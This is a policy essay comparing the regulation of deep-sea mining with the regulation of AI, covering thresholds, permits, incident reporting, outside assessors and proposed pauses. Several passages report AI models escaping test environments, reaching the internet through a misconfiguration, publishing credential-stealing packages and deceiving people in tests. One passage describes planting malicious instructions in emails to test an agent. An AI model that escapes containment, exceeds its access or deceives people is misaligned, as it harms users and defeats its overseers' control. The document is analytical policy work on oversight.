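The ISA's Council decided in November 2022 that it wanted binding thresholds with early warnings. An expert group published its draft, *Development of environmental threshold values* (International Seabed Authority, 2026), in August. The draft divides the area around a mine into three zones. In the zone of high impact, mostly the ground the machine drives over, damage is severe and possibly irreversible. In the zone of moderate impact, animals are harmed but should recover. Farther out, conditions change but stay within their natural range. *Ecological reference points*, such as a certain percentage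 of a population being affected, mark the boundaries. Moderate damage in the outer zone counts as an early warning.

The experts have not settled most of the numbers. For toxic metals, they considered borrowing coastal water-quality guidelines, which aim to protect 95 or 99 per cent of species, but deep-sea animals may react differently. They also considered setting the limit from the local baseline:

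threshold = average + n × standard deviation

If a metal averages 10 units with a standard deviation of 2, choosing n = 3 sets the limit three standard deviations above the average, at 16. The experts disagreed about which method was better, and some objected that there is not yet a scientific basis for choosing n. A contractor who measured the baseline carelessly would also get a looser limit, because careless measurement adds scatter. If it doubled the standard deviation to 4, the limit would rise to 22.

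Turbidity, or cloudiness, looks more promising because the deep sea is normally so clear that a sediment cloud stands out. The experts combined laboratory results into a curve showing how sponges and corals respond as sediment increases. They want experiments on more kinds of animals, with exposures as long as those from real mining, before relying on such curves.

For noise, the experts would follow existing guidelines for marine mammals and fish, but there are none for invertebrates. There are also no established thresholds for light in the deep sea, though bright lamps can permanently blind some animals there. For now, the experts suggest simple operating rules, such as using dimmer or red lights where possible.

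Brazil and Ireland had told the Council in July that the data were insufficient for some thresholds, and Switzerland also saw considerable gaps. The Philippines nevertheless called thresholds a prerequisite for any mining. The African Group wanted exceeding a threshold to trigger mandatory responses, up to suspending the work. Mandatory responses matter as much as the numbers, because without them a company can exceed a limit indefinitely.

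Comments on the draft were due by 2 November. According to the International Seabed Authority's *Development of Environmental Threshold Values*, the Legal and Technical Commission will consider them and then make recommendations to the Council. DOSI, the network of deep-sea scientists that objected to the 2022 test, warns that without validated indicators and defined thresholds, nobody can detect harm early or show that it has become "serious". It also wants contractors to monitor contamination beyond their own areas, since sediment clouds and animals cross the boundaries.

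### Damage that stopping cannot repair

Critics object that adaptive management makes little sense when the damage is permanent. Berman and colleagues expect mining to do great harm to ecosystems that differ over short distances and recover very slowly. If monitoring shows in the fifth year that the mine was a mistake, the regulator can change the terms for the sixth year but can't restore what the company mined in the first five.

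This objection seems decisive for the mined ground. The regulator has to decide whether to sacrifice that ground before granting the permit, and later monitoring can't improve the decision. The objection is weaker for the seabed around the mine. If sediment turns out to travel 20 kilometres instead of two, stopping after the first 100 square kilometres protects the seabed around the next thousand square kilometres that would have been mined.

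Adaptive management can therefore limit the size of a permanent mistake if the regulator permits the mine in small pieces and decides again before each one. A company will reasonably reply that nobody would finance a mining ship with only the first 100 square kilometres guaranteed. If mining is profitable only at a scale where a mistake would be unacceptable, adaptive management doesn't solve the problem.

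### The case for outcome-based rules

A condition can specify the result a company must achieve or the way it must work. At the July session, Nauru (listed there as Naoero) argued for outcome-based rules. So did the Enterprise, the ISA body meant to mine on behalf of all countries. Its interim head said that such rules encourage innovation, let companies use the best available technology and shorten the regulations. He also wanted clear thresholds, because the Enterprise needs to know in advance what it must do.

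One draft requirement would make applicants base their environmental impact statements on at least 15 years of monitoring. Some delegates called this infeasible and wanted the rule to describe the expected outcome instead of a number of years. Others replied that the record must be long enough to show natural variation. The number of years is a crude measure of what the regulator wants to know, because a company with good instruments might learn more in five years than a careless one would in fifteen.

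But an outcome-based rule works only if someone can measure the outcome. Forbidding harmful noise does little for deep-sea invertebrates while nobody knows which noises harm them. The African Group held that outcome-based rules should not replace minimum requirements and mandatory safeguards where the environment needs them. That seems right, and the proposed lighting rules are a good example. The regulator can require dim red lamps now and replace that rule with a measured limit once scientists have worked one out.

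The same choice arises with AI. A hospital can count double-bookings, so the regulator can set a limit on them and let the developer decide how to meet it. Leaks of patients' records are harder to notice, so it is safer to deny the agent access to medical notes it doesn't need.

### Thresholds on what a model can do

AI companies' own safety frameworks rely mainly on *capability thresholds*. The company tests whether a model can do something dangerous, such as help a novice make a biological weapon, and promises particular safeguards if the model can. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes a good framework as a set of if-then rules based on measurements of the danger and of how well the safeguards work. If the danger reaches a set threshold, the safeguards have to meet a threshold for effectiveness. If the company can't achieve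 that, it should pause development or deployment.

The ISA's experts similarly distinguish measuring a pressure, such as metal in the water, from measuring the health of the animals. The pressure is often quicker to measure. A sensor can record sediment all day, while counting the worms in mud samples takes months. Like the sediment sensor, a capability test measures a possible cause of harm.

A regulator has to rely on such tests when it can't wait to count the harm. It can set a limit of 15 double-bookings, but it can't set a similar limit for engineered epidemics. As Stelling and colleagues point out, the aviation and nuclear power industries learned much of their safety practice from accidents, while some AI accidents could be global or irreversible.

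Capability thresholds are weak because nobody has a curve that relates a model's test scores to harm. Biologists can produce the sediment curve by exposing sponges to increasing amounts of mud and recording what happens. For AI, the laboratory trial in which novices gained no clear advantage from models suggests that test scores can be only loosely related to harm. A limit on observed harm is therefore better for common, repairable mistakes. Many deployments need both kinds of threshold, because the same agent can make small mistakes every week and also be capable of causing a disaster.

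Stelling and colleagues scored twelve company frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework came first with 34 per cent, and Cohere's came last with 8 per cent. All scored below 25 per cent for stating how much risk the company would accept. Many used phrases such as "may consider" when describing important steps like pausing development. The scores cover only what the companies had written, not what they do, and the standard may be harsh for such a young industry. But a framework that combined the best existing practice on each point would have scored 54 per cent, so the companies could have promised much more.

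California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework, which gives the developer a reason to promise little and word it vaguely. A regulator should instead write the thresholds into the permit. It will also have to revise them, because there is still a "notable lack of stable scientific consensus" (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*). Publishing the reasons for each revision would make it easier to tell whether the regulator had learned something or given in to pressure.

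### Reporting incidents

Thresholds only cover harms that someone thought to measure, so a permit also needs a duty to report unexpected incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. OpenAI reported this to the EU's AI Office. The legal analysis in LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* suggests that the office may not be told about the next such incident.

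The AI Act requires the makers of the most capable models to report "serious incidents", which it defines by their results, such as a death or serious harm to property. "Property" appears to mean physical objects, so a break-in that damages only data may not count. The European Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, but they aren't binding. The main model involved was also internal, and it is unclear how far the act covers models that a company has never put on the market. OpenAI did not report an incident in May in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a registry of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials.

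California's reporting law has similar gaps. A developer has to report the theft of a model's weights only if the theft leads to death or injury. LawAI recommends that developers report observable events, such as a model getting around its developer's controls, whether or not anyone is harmed. Developers could then decide whether to report an event without judging how dangerous it was. LawAI would also require reports of near misses and let the state investigate.

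A strict reporting duty can discourage companies from looking for incidents, so LawAI wants them to maintain reasonable detection procedures as well. For Europe, it suggests protecting companies from sanctions over incidents they report, as aviation regulators do. This protection makes sense for an honest mistake, but the permit should treat concealing an incident as a breach in itself.

### Outside assessors

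Even a good reporting rule depends on the company's own account of what happened. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff of the evaluator METR access similar to an employee's. They work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so it lets evaluators see this material and publish their conclusions. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require redactions.

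Those redactions soon affected METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a 5 November report on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR was allowed to disclose this and listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

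Outsiders can't check conclusions like these, although it helps to know that evidence is missing. The access was still worth having. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the public version of an August report from Anthropic put the speed-up in its research at less than a factor of two. In the private version, the central estimate was only just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement may have been accurate, but it left out how close the company was to the threshold.

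OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will each work inside the company within an agreed scope. They will publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These arrangements are voluntary, and the companies chose their assessors. Under a permit, the regulator could choose the assessor and receive every report in full, with redactions only in the public copy. It could also limit publication delays to 30 days. The official deciding whether to renew the permit would then see the evidence, and the developer's trade secrets would be just as safe from competitors.

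### How often companies do the promised research

Many permit conditions are promises to find something out later, and drug regulation has a long record of such promises. Carpenter and Ezell describe how the FDA, after approving a drug, can require further trials, collect reports of side effects, change the label or withdraw the drug. Companies made 85 commitments to carry out follow-up studies of drugs approved in 2008. By 2013 they had fulfilled 26 of them, or 31 per cent.

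Later figures are better. In *The Fate of FDA Postapproval Studies* (2017), Steven Woloshin and colleagues followed 614 studies that companies agreed to or the FDA required in 2009 and 2010. After five or six years, the companies had completed just over half and had not started about a fifth. A law that took effect in March 2008 probably helped, because it let the FDA require safety studies, set deadlines and fine companies that missed them. But the two counts cover different studies, so the law may not explain all of the improvement.

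The FDA's *accelerated approval* is the closest parallel to an AI permit granted on limited evidence. The agency lets a company sell a drug because it improves an early sign, such as tumour size, but the company must later confirm in trials that patients benefit. In 2022 the US health department's inspector general found that 104 of 278 such approvals still had incomplete confirmatory trials, and that in 35 of those 104 a trial had passed its original completion date.

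Congress tightened the rules that December. The FDA can now require the confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves the drug, and companies must report progress about every six months. The power to require an early start is probably the more useful change, because once a drug is on sale, the company has less reason to hurry and patients have less reason to join a trial in which they might get a placebo.

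Congress also sped up withdrawals, which had been too slow. Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, received accelerated approval in 2011. Its confirmatory trial failed in 2019, but the FDA did not complete the withdrawal until April 2023. An AI developer should therefore have its logging in place and its assessor at work before the permit takes effect. If the developer only promised to arrange them within six months, the model could easily be replaced before then.

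### Expiry dates, bonds and insurance

An expiry date gives the company a reason to deliver data on time. If a permit lasts until the regulator proves there is a problem, the company benefits from delivering data late, but if the permit ends after a year unless the regulator renews it, the company could lose it by doing so. Expiry dates fail when renewal becomes automatic, which is likely if hundreds of permits expire in the same month and the regulator has ten people to read the applications.

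A *bond* is money a company sets aside before it starts and forfeits if it leaves damage or breaks its conditions. It protects the public if the company goes bankrupt, which can happen in seabed mining. Nautilus Minerals, which had permission to mine off Papua New Guinea, collapsed in 2019 before mining anything commercially, and the government lost about $120 million it had invested. If a company fails after mining starts, a bond can at least pay for years of monitoring.

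The regulator needs some idea of the likely damage to set the size of a bond, and that damage is hard to estimate without a baseline. Berman and colleagues argue that financial guarantees require robust environmental information. Money also cannot replace the nodules. Bonds are better suited to costs that someone can price, such as hiring temporary staff after an AI agent is switched off.

Insurance can cover larger losses, and an insurer has its own reasons to inspect a customer. But insurers set prices from past claims, and there are few for new AI systems. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large insurers had asked US regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from business policies. If nobody will insure AI systems, compulsory insurance might keep even harmless ones off the market. The damage from a catastrophe could also exceed what any insurer can pay,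 so insurance can't replace a power to stop the system.

### Withdrawing a permit

A regulator that tries to withdraw a permit without a clear procedure may end up in court. The ISA is investigating whether some exploration contractors have broken their obligations. Two of them, NORI and Tonga Offshore Mining, took the ISA to the Seabed Disputes Chamber. *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) describes these as the first contentious cases before the Chamber. On 18 July 2026 the Chamber ordered the ISA to follow due process, clarify its questions and give the companies reasonable time to answer.

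The Council extended NORI's exploration contract two days later, while the inquiry continued. Several states said the extension did not prejudge the outcome, but Greenpeace had warned that companies could take a lack of consequences as permission. The Council then gave the Commission until July 2027 to clarify its questions to the contractors. An AI regulator could avoid much of this by stating in the permit which breaches end the permit, how long the company has to respond, and whether the system stays off in the meantime.

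Withdrawing a system that runs on the developer's computers is technically easy, but users may resist. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, so many people complained that the company restored the model for paying customers within days. A hospital that had replaced its schedulers with an AI agent would have a stronger case than those users for keeping it.

Nobody can recall released model weights, because anyone who downloads them can run the model without contacting the developer. People can also copy the files, rename them or remove the safeguards through further training. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but within about a week someone had posted the weights on a public forum. Meta asked websites to remove them, but copies kept circulating.

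After a developer releases a model's weights, a regulator can still order hosting sites and businesses to stop offering the model. That would reduce ordinary use but do little against a criminal who already has a copy. The developer therefore has to satisfy every important condition before releasing the weights. The regulator could first require six months of use on the developer's own computers, while the regulator can still enforce a threshold.

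### Conditions for a hospital scheduling agent

Suppose the scheduling agent has passed its trial, and the regulator permits it in 20 hospitals that together make 1,000 bookings a day. At the staff's known rate of one double-booking per 10,000 bookings, the regulator would expect nine in 90 days.

In the trial, the alarm went off at 15 double-bookings. An agent as good as the staff has about a 4 per cent chance of reaching 15 in any 90-day period, so if 15 ended the permit, such an agent would have about a 16 per cent chance of losing it within a year by bad luck. It is better to use 15 as a warning and 20 as the point where the agent must stop. An agent as good as the staff has only about a 0.1 per cent chance of reaching 20 in a given period, while one with three times the staff's error rate has a 93 per cent chance. An agent with twice the staff's error rate would reach 20 only about 35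 per cent of the time, so the warning has to lead to a serious investigation.

The bond should cover the cost of switching the agent off. If 40 temporary schedulers cost $250 a day each, hiring them for 60 days would cost $600,000. Adding $20,000 in compensation for each of 20 double-bookings brings the bond to $1 million.

| Measurement | Deadline | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Double-bookings reach 15 in a 90-day period | Staff approve every booking from the next day; the assessor reports within 14 days | Agent stops if the report is late or finds a fault that the developer has not fixed |
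| Double-bookings reach 20 in the same period | Same day | Agent stops in all 20 hospitals until the regulator publishes a new decision |
| Agent opens medical notes it doesn't need, or alters a log | Hospital and developer report within 24 hours, even if nobody was harmed | Agent stops at that hospital; concealing the incident ends the permit |
| Days of logs missing from the regulator's copy | Hospital fills any gap within three days | Agent stops at that hospital until the logs are complete |
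| Double-bookings in operating-theatre records that the logs missed | Assessor compares them within 30 days of each quarter's end | Regulator corrects the counts and applies both limits to the new totals |
| Backlog after one week each quarter without the agent | Hospital reports within seven days | If the backlog exceeds two days' work, the hospital adds staff within 60 days or loses the agent |
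| Share of planted malicious instructions that a new version obeys | Developer submits results 30 days before the update | No update if the share is higher than for the current version |
| Balance of the $1 million bond | Paid before the start; refilled within ten days of any payment | Permit lapses |
| Full results for the first nine months | End of the ninth month | Agent stops after twelve months unless the regulator publishes a renewal |

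The purpose of the week without the agent is to check that the hospital still has people who can do the job. The week is too short to measure the staff's error rate again, since they would make fewer than one double-booking on average in 7,000 bookings.

As a capability test, the developer plants instructions in emails that the agent reads, such as a request to send out a list of patients, and counts how often the agent obeys. The regulator can't wait for a real leak to get this information, and the hospital might never notice one.

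Someone also has to read the logs and act on them. If the regulator has enough staff to follow only five hospitals closely, it should permit the agent in no more than five.

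## Designing a pause or moratorium

Permit conditions are useful when a regulator can say what each applicant has to fix. Sometimes the regulator has the same doubt about every applicant. For example, if nobody knows how far mining sediment drifts, no company can tell the International Seabed Authority (ISA). Governments can then suspend the whole activity until someone finds the answer.

### Six forms of restraint

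People who call for a "pause" can mean different things. Singh and colleagues sort the proposals for the seabed into six forms, which states could combine or adopt one after another.

| Form | Who decides | What ends it | How binding it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boycott | Companies, banks, consumers or states that refuse to deal in seabed metals | Each of them changes its mind | Not binding |
| Political condition | One state, which promises not to mine or sponsor mining until certain conditions hold | That state decides that they hold | A political promise |
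| De facto moratorium | Nobody formally, but ISA members accept that mining should not start yet | The missing rules or knowledge arrive, or members stop accepting it | Not binding in itself |
| Precautionary pause | ISA members together, with or without a formal decision | Members become willing to proceed | Depends on whether they adopt a decision |
| Formal moratorium | The ISA, in a decision that sets conditions or a period | An agreed procedure finds that the conditions hold, or members review it when the period ends | Binding on members if the decision says so |
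| Ban | The ISA, with no end date | Members vote to reverse it | Binding until they do |

The seabed arguably has a de facto moratorium now. In July 2023 the ISA's Council stated that commercial mining "should not be carried out" without exploitation rules, and the Council still hasn't adopted any. The moratorium is easy to maintain because the Council can adopt those rules only by consensus, so one objection can block them. But if delegates reach a deal next year, the moratorium ends, whether or not anyone has learned more about the seabed. In *Deep-Sea Mining Ban Is No Cause for Celebration*, published in July 2025, the columnist David Fickling called the situation a "de-facto ban" and told those celebrating it to curb their enthusiasm.

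A precautionary pause and a formal moratorium would have the same effect at first, but they end differently. Members can lift a pause whenever they feel ready, while a moratorium obliges someone to check whether its conditions hold. This makes a pause easier to agree to and to abandon. Of the 32 states that Singh and colleagues listed in August 2024, 25 wanted a precautionary pause, six wanted a moratorium, and one, France, wanted a ban.

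### The campaign to pause seabed mining

The first seabed moratorium predates the ISA. In December 1969 the UN General Assembly declared that states and companies were "bound to refrain" from exploiting the international seabed until an international regime existed. Developing countries led the push for the resolution, against fierce opposition from developed ones. It passed by 62 votes to 28, with 28 abstentions, and like others of its kind was not legally binding.

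It is also unclear whether that moratorium has ended. The Convention on the Law of the Sea came into force in 1994 and created the ISA, so the regime has arguably existed for more than thirty years. Singh and colleagues point out that one could also call it unfinished, since the ISA is still writing the rules for mining.

Until 2021, only a few environmental groups and well-known campaigners were asking for a new moratorium on deep-sea mining. Then Nauru invoked a treaty deadline meant to speed up the rules, and alarmed governments began to join them. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin counted 46 countries in favour of a moratorium or precautionary pause by the end of July 2026. Michel, a former president of Seychelles, counts 45 in *Kingston’s Disappointment Should Not Extinguish Our Hope for the Deep Ocean*, along with more than 70 companies, 82 financial institutions and over 900 scientists.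 He admits that Seychelles has not joined them, although it has banned mining in its own waters.

Most of these governments cite missing science, though they have other reasons too. ISA members have not agreed how to share the proceeds or set up an inspection system, and critics complain that the Legal and Technical Commission explains too little about how it reaches decisions. Pew Charitable Trusts, which campaigns for a moratorium, cites research that found up to 30 major policy issues unresolved in the draft rules. It adds that the ISA would have to issue permits, enforce them and collect royalties, jobs that countries usually give to separate bodies.

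Supporters' varied reasons have helped the campaign grow, but may also split it. A government that worries mainly about royalties could support mining as soon as it gets a good deal, even without a finished baseline. Supporters have not tried to stop the rule-writing, and three of them, Chile, Costa Rica and Fiji, have led working groups on the rules.

The ISA's Assembly is the natural place to adopt a pause, since every member state belongs to it. In 2023 five states asked it to debate a "precautionary recess", but a few others used procedural objections to keep the item off the agenda. Nine states tried again in 2024 with a broader item on protecting the marine environment. The Assembly held that debate, and many states welcomed the idea, but a sizeable number replied that the Council should make a recommendation first or that environmental protection belonged in the mining rules. In 2025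 members were still divided over the Assembly's role and whether existing law was adequate.

The campaign would also struggle to win a vote. When the Assembly can't reach consensus, it decides matters of substance by a two-thirds majority of those voting. Only 85 member states attended in July 2026. If all 46 supporters had attended and voted for a pause, 24 votes against would have defeated it. Even a two-thirds majority might not have been enough, because the 1994 agreement that amended the treaty's mining provisions requires the Assembly to base its decisions on the Council's recommendations on matters where both have authority.

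Opponents of a pause can therefore block it in the Assembly, and any Council member that supports a pause can block the rules in the Council.

### Whether the treaty requires a pause

In 2023, a group of barristers wrote a legal opinion, published by Pew, arguing that the Convention permits a pause and, in present circumstances, requires one. The ISA must protect the marine environment effectively from mining and ensure that mining benefits humankind as a whole. The barristers argue that nothing in the Convention lets the ISA trade environmental protection for profit, however large, and that it must not let mining begin if it knows too little to meet both duties.

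Opponents reply that the treaty presupposes mining. Article 150 refers to "the development of the resources of the Area" (the international seabed), and under other articles the ISA is to organise and control mining there. Under the 1994 agreement, a company is expected to apply for exploitation when its 15-year exploration contract runs out. A company that has spent a decade and tens of millions of dollars exploring on that understanding has some reason to feel cheated if exploitation is never allowed.

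Singh and colleagues answer that the provision about moving on to exploitation addresses contractors and does not require states to let them mine. It also allows extensions of up to five years at a time, so the ISA can keep a company's place in the queue during a pause. Two of the three advise governments on seabed mining, including some that support a pause, but their answer seems right for a temporary measure, because a treaty can anticipate an industry without setting a start date.

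A permanent ban would be harder to defend. The treaty provides for a conference to review the whole mining regime, but that conference must maintain a system of "equitable exploitation" and can't take away rights under existing contracts.

It is less certain that the law *requires* a pause than that it allows one, because the requirement depends on what "effective protection" means, and the treaty doesn't settle this. If effective protection rules out destroying any habitat, no nodule mine could ever comply, and the barristers' argument would support a permanent ban, not just a pause. If it means keeping serious damage within the mined area, a good enough baseline might one day show that a mine complies.

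### Four earlier pauses

The best-known marine moratorium is on commercial whaling. A UN conference recommended a non-binding ten-year halt in 1972, and the International Whaling Commission adopted a binding moratorium in 1982. The decision required the Commission to assess its effects on whale stocks by 1990 and consider changing the catch limits. But lifting the moratorium takes a three-quarters majority, which its opponents have never had, so it remains in force. Members could opt out. Norway did and still hunts whales, and Japan left the Commission in 2019.

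Before it left the International Whaling Commission, Japan relied heavily on the whaling convention's exemption for scientific research. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that one of Japan's Antarctic programmes, which had killed about 3,600 minke whales, was not for the purposes of research. Japan could point to only two peer-reviewed papers from the programme. A pause needs a research exemption, but someone has to limit how much activity the exemption allows and check that the research is published.

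Governments banned Antarctic mining before it began. They spent years negotiating a convention to regulate it and adopted one in 1988, but France and Australia then refused to sign. Three years later, the same group of countries agreed to a protocol that prohibits all mineral activity except scientific research. Any party can ask for a review of the prohibition after 2048, but it continues unless a binding system for deciding whether mining is acceptable has come into force, so the common claim that it expires in 2048 is wrong. The episode weakens the argument that a body created to regulate mining can't change direction.

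The 2018 agreement on fishing in the central Arctic Ocean is probably the best model for a pause when a baseline is missing. Melting ice was opening waters where nobody had fished commercially. Nine countries and the European Union, including the main potential fishing powers, agreed not to fish there commercially for 16 years from 2021 and to run a joint research programme in the meantime. After that, the agreement renews automatically every five years unless a party objects. It was easier to reach because no fleet was yet making money there, an advantage AI regulators seldom have except with systems that nobody has built yet.

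An international pause has little effect on a company unless a national authority enforces it. In 2008 two groups of treaty members opposed ocean fertilisation, the practice of adding iron or other nutrients to the sea so that plankton grow and absorb carbon dioxide. Both decisions allowed for scientific research, and neither was legally binding. In 2012 a private company spread about 100 tonnes of iron sulphate off western Canada, hoping to help salmon.

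A proposed moratorium can be useful even if it is rejected. In 2006 the UN General Assembly turned down a moratorium on bottom trawling, but the debate led it to tell regional fisheries bodies to find and protect vulnerable seabed ecosystems. Singh and colleagues credit this instruction with reducing some of the damage from trawling.

### Proposals to pause AI

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Under the proposal, laboratories would use the time to write shared safety rules for outside experts to audit, and governments would impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused to pause. No major laboratory joined this precautionary pause, and Elon Musk, who had signed the letter,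 announced his own AI company that July.

An outsider also could not have checked whether the letter's pause covered a rival's next model, because OpenAI had not disclosed how much computing power it used to train GPT-4 and the letter offered no other measure of "more powerful".

The institute's statement of October 2025 called for a narrower but longer halt, a prohibition on developing *superintelligence*, meaning AI that would outperform people at nearly all mental tasks. The prohibition would end only once there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build such a system safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Because it has conditions for ending, the prohibition is in form a moratorium. But the statement does not specify who would judge whether the conditions had been met, or what share of scientists would have to agree for there to be a consensus.

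*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a halt that could last for decades, during which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and verify compliance by tracking chips. The paper concedes that this would give up America's technological lead, risk leaking sensitive information during inspections and impose costs on industry and financial markets, but argues that racing ahead would be worse.

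Some legislators want to act without waiting for a treaty. British lawmakers have tried to ban superintelligent AI, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. The bill combines a permanent ban on superintelligence with a temporary moratorium on "advanced" AI.

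*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill would pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more computing operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. GPT-4 probably used about twice that much in 2022, so the pause would cover many models. It would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that they would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment.

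The ban's scope is less clear than the pause's. Sanders and Casar's early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined superintelligence to include any system that could match people "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Stan reports that the introduced version applies to systems that outperform humans in *most* domains or tasks. This is an improvement because today's models could arguably meet the first definition, but a court would still have to decide how to count tasks.

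Roll Call reports that the bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to deceive humans. Researchers have caught current models deceiving people in tests. Read literally, this provision could ban products that millions of people use every day.

The pause's exit test has a different weakness, because it depends on the government's readiness and doesn't directly measure safety. A president who disliked AI could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, while one who liked it could fill them in a month and issue weak rules. The sponsors can fairly answer that the pause is only meant to last until there is a permit system for judging safety. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, reports that the department could adjust the definition of "advanced" AI as technology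 changed, which would help keep the threshold current.

The Associated Press said the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Wilkins reports that since the November elections, Democratic representative Yassamin Ansari has called for her party to make a pause and a ban its first priority when it takes control. It is unclear whether moderate Democrats agree.

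### The company pauses of 2026

The only AI pauses so far have been ones companies imposed on themselves. They most resemble the political condition in Singh and colleagues' list, because each company decides for itself when it has kept its promise.

OpenAI paused training twice. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (Axios, 2026) reports that in August the company announced a two-week halt to some of its reinforcement learning. In September, an internal model exploited a network misconfiguration and gained limited access to the internet, according to *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* says the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. Its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and its strongest models continue to test the containment.

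This pause lasted only eleven days, partly because OpenAI's engineers had a specific fault to fix and could test the repair. Outsiders still had to take the company's word that this was long enough.

Anthropic's 2023 safety policy committed it to stop training if its models' abilities outran its safeguards. It dropped that commitment in February 2026, arguing that one company stopping alone might make the world less safe if others carried on. But on 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company was delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. No incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic will also hold back general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve and, as an experiment, will wait 14 days before using each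 new frontier model for research on capabilities.

Anthropic's training delay will probably do little to postpone dangerous capabilities. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimates a median postponement of two to three days, or about 6 per cent of a six-week delay. Such a small effect is plausible because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues and its competitors can keep training.

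Still, delay is only part of the purpose of a pause. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to fix a weakness that would have let someone steal the model, the pause will have been worthwhile. To judge that, outsiders would need to know which weaknesses Anthropic meant to fix and whether it fixed them.

### Objections to pausing

A pause may reduce the research needed to end it. In July 2026, Sissel Eriksen, chair of the International Seabed Authority's Legal and Technical Commission, told the Council that contractors were slowing their exploration, which they blame on the unfinished exploitation rules. Contractors fund much of the deep-sea research, so a long wait could leave the baseline as incomplete as it was at the start.

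The contractors have an interest in this explanation, because it puts pressure on the ISA to finish the rules. Weak metal prices or nervous investors could also have contributed. But the explanation is plausible, since a company has little reason to pay for surveys if it can't tell whether they will ever lead to a mine, or what it would have to prove to open one.

Not every pause would necessarily have this effect. The companies are cutting back under an open-ended delay, without a formal moratorium. Singh and colleagues suggest that a ban would reduce research funding, while a pause that depended on meeting set scientific criteria might start a rush to meet them. Nobody has tried such a pause on the seabed, so its effect remains a guess, but companies would at least know which surveys to pay for if they wanted permits to become available again.

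Governments could also pay for the research themselves. Contractors had spent $414 million on environmental studies by 2024, under a system that issued its first contracts in 2001. That averages less than $20 million a year, though recent spending is surely higher because most of the contracts are newer. But even $60 million a year, divided among the 46 governments that want a pause, would be about $1.3 million each, and if they aren't willing to pay that, there is reason to question how much they want the research done.

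With AI, this objection applies to some pauses more than others. If developers stop training larger models, researchers can still study the existing ones, and may do it better when new models aren't replacing them every few months. If schools or hospitals stop using a system altogether, nobody can learn how it affects them. But that kind of pause preserves the comparison group, which is a large advantage. METR's programmers would not give up AI once they were used to it, but if a regulator keeps a scheduling agent out of most hospitals for a year, those hospitals will still have schedulers who can show how people do the job without it.

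Another objection is that a pause may never end. The whaling moratorium has lasted 36 years past its review, and people can still argue about whether the 1969 resolution has expired. Scientists can always find something else to study in the deep sea. Singh and colleagues also accept that more knowledge might make safe mining look less likely, which would turn a pause into a ban. A ban would be reasonable if the evidence supported it, but governments should then have to defend it openly. If they leave the conditions for ending a pause vague, they can keep a ban in place without arguing for it.

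Pauses can also give up large benefits, but the loss from a short pause on seabed mining appears small. The nodules contain no important metal that miners can't get on land. The biggest land-based mining companies have not invested in the seabed, and Rio Tinto said in 2023 that it did not currently support mining it. Markets can also adapt. When China restricted rare earth exports in 2010, prices rose and mines elsewhere reopened, although one American mine went bankrupt after prices fell again. Seabed mining can also hurt others, including developing countries that depend on exporting the same metals from land. The effect of a pause lasting decades is harder to predict, and seabed supplies could make importing countries less dependent on a few producers.

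The potential loss is much larger for AI. Existing models would stay in use during a pause on new ones, but nobody can get the next model's abilities from another supplier, as a battery maker can buy nickel from another mine. Casar says his bill would not pause all AI and that he is excited about "medical breakthroughs". Yet a limit based only on computing power applies equally to a model for designing medicines and one for breaking into computers. This is a good reason to pause particular dangerous activities where possible, and to keep a general pause short unless the feared harm is irreversible, in which case waiting is worth more.

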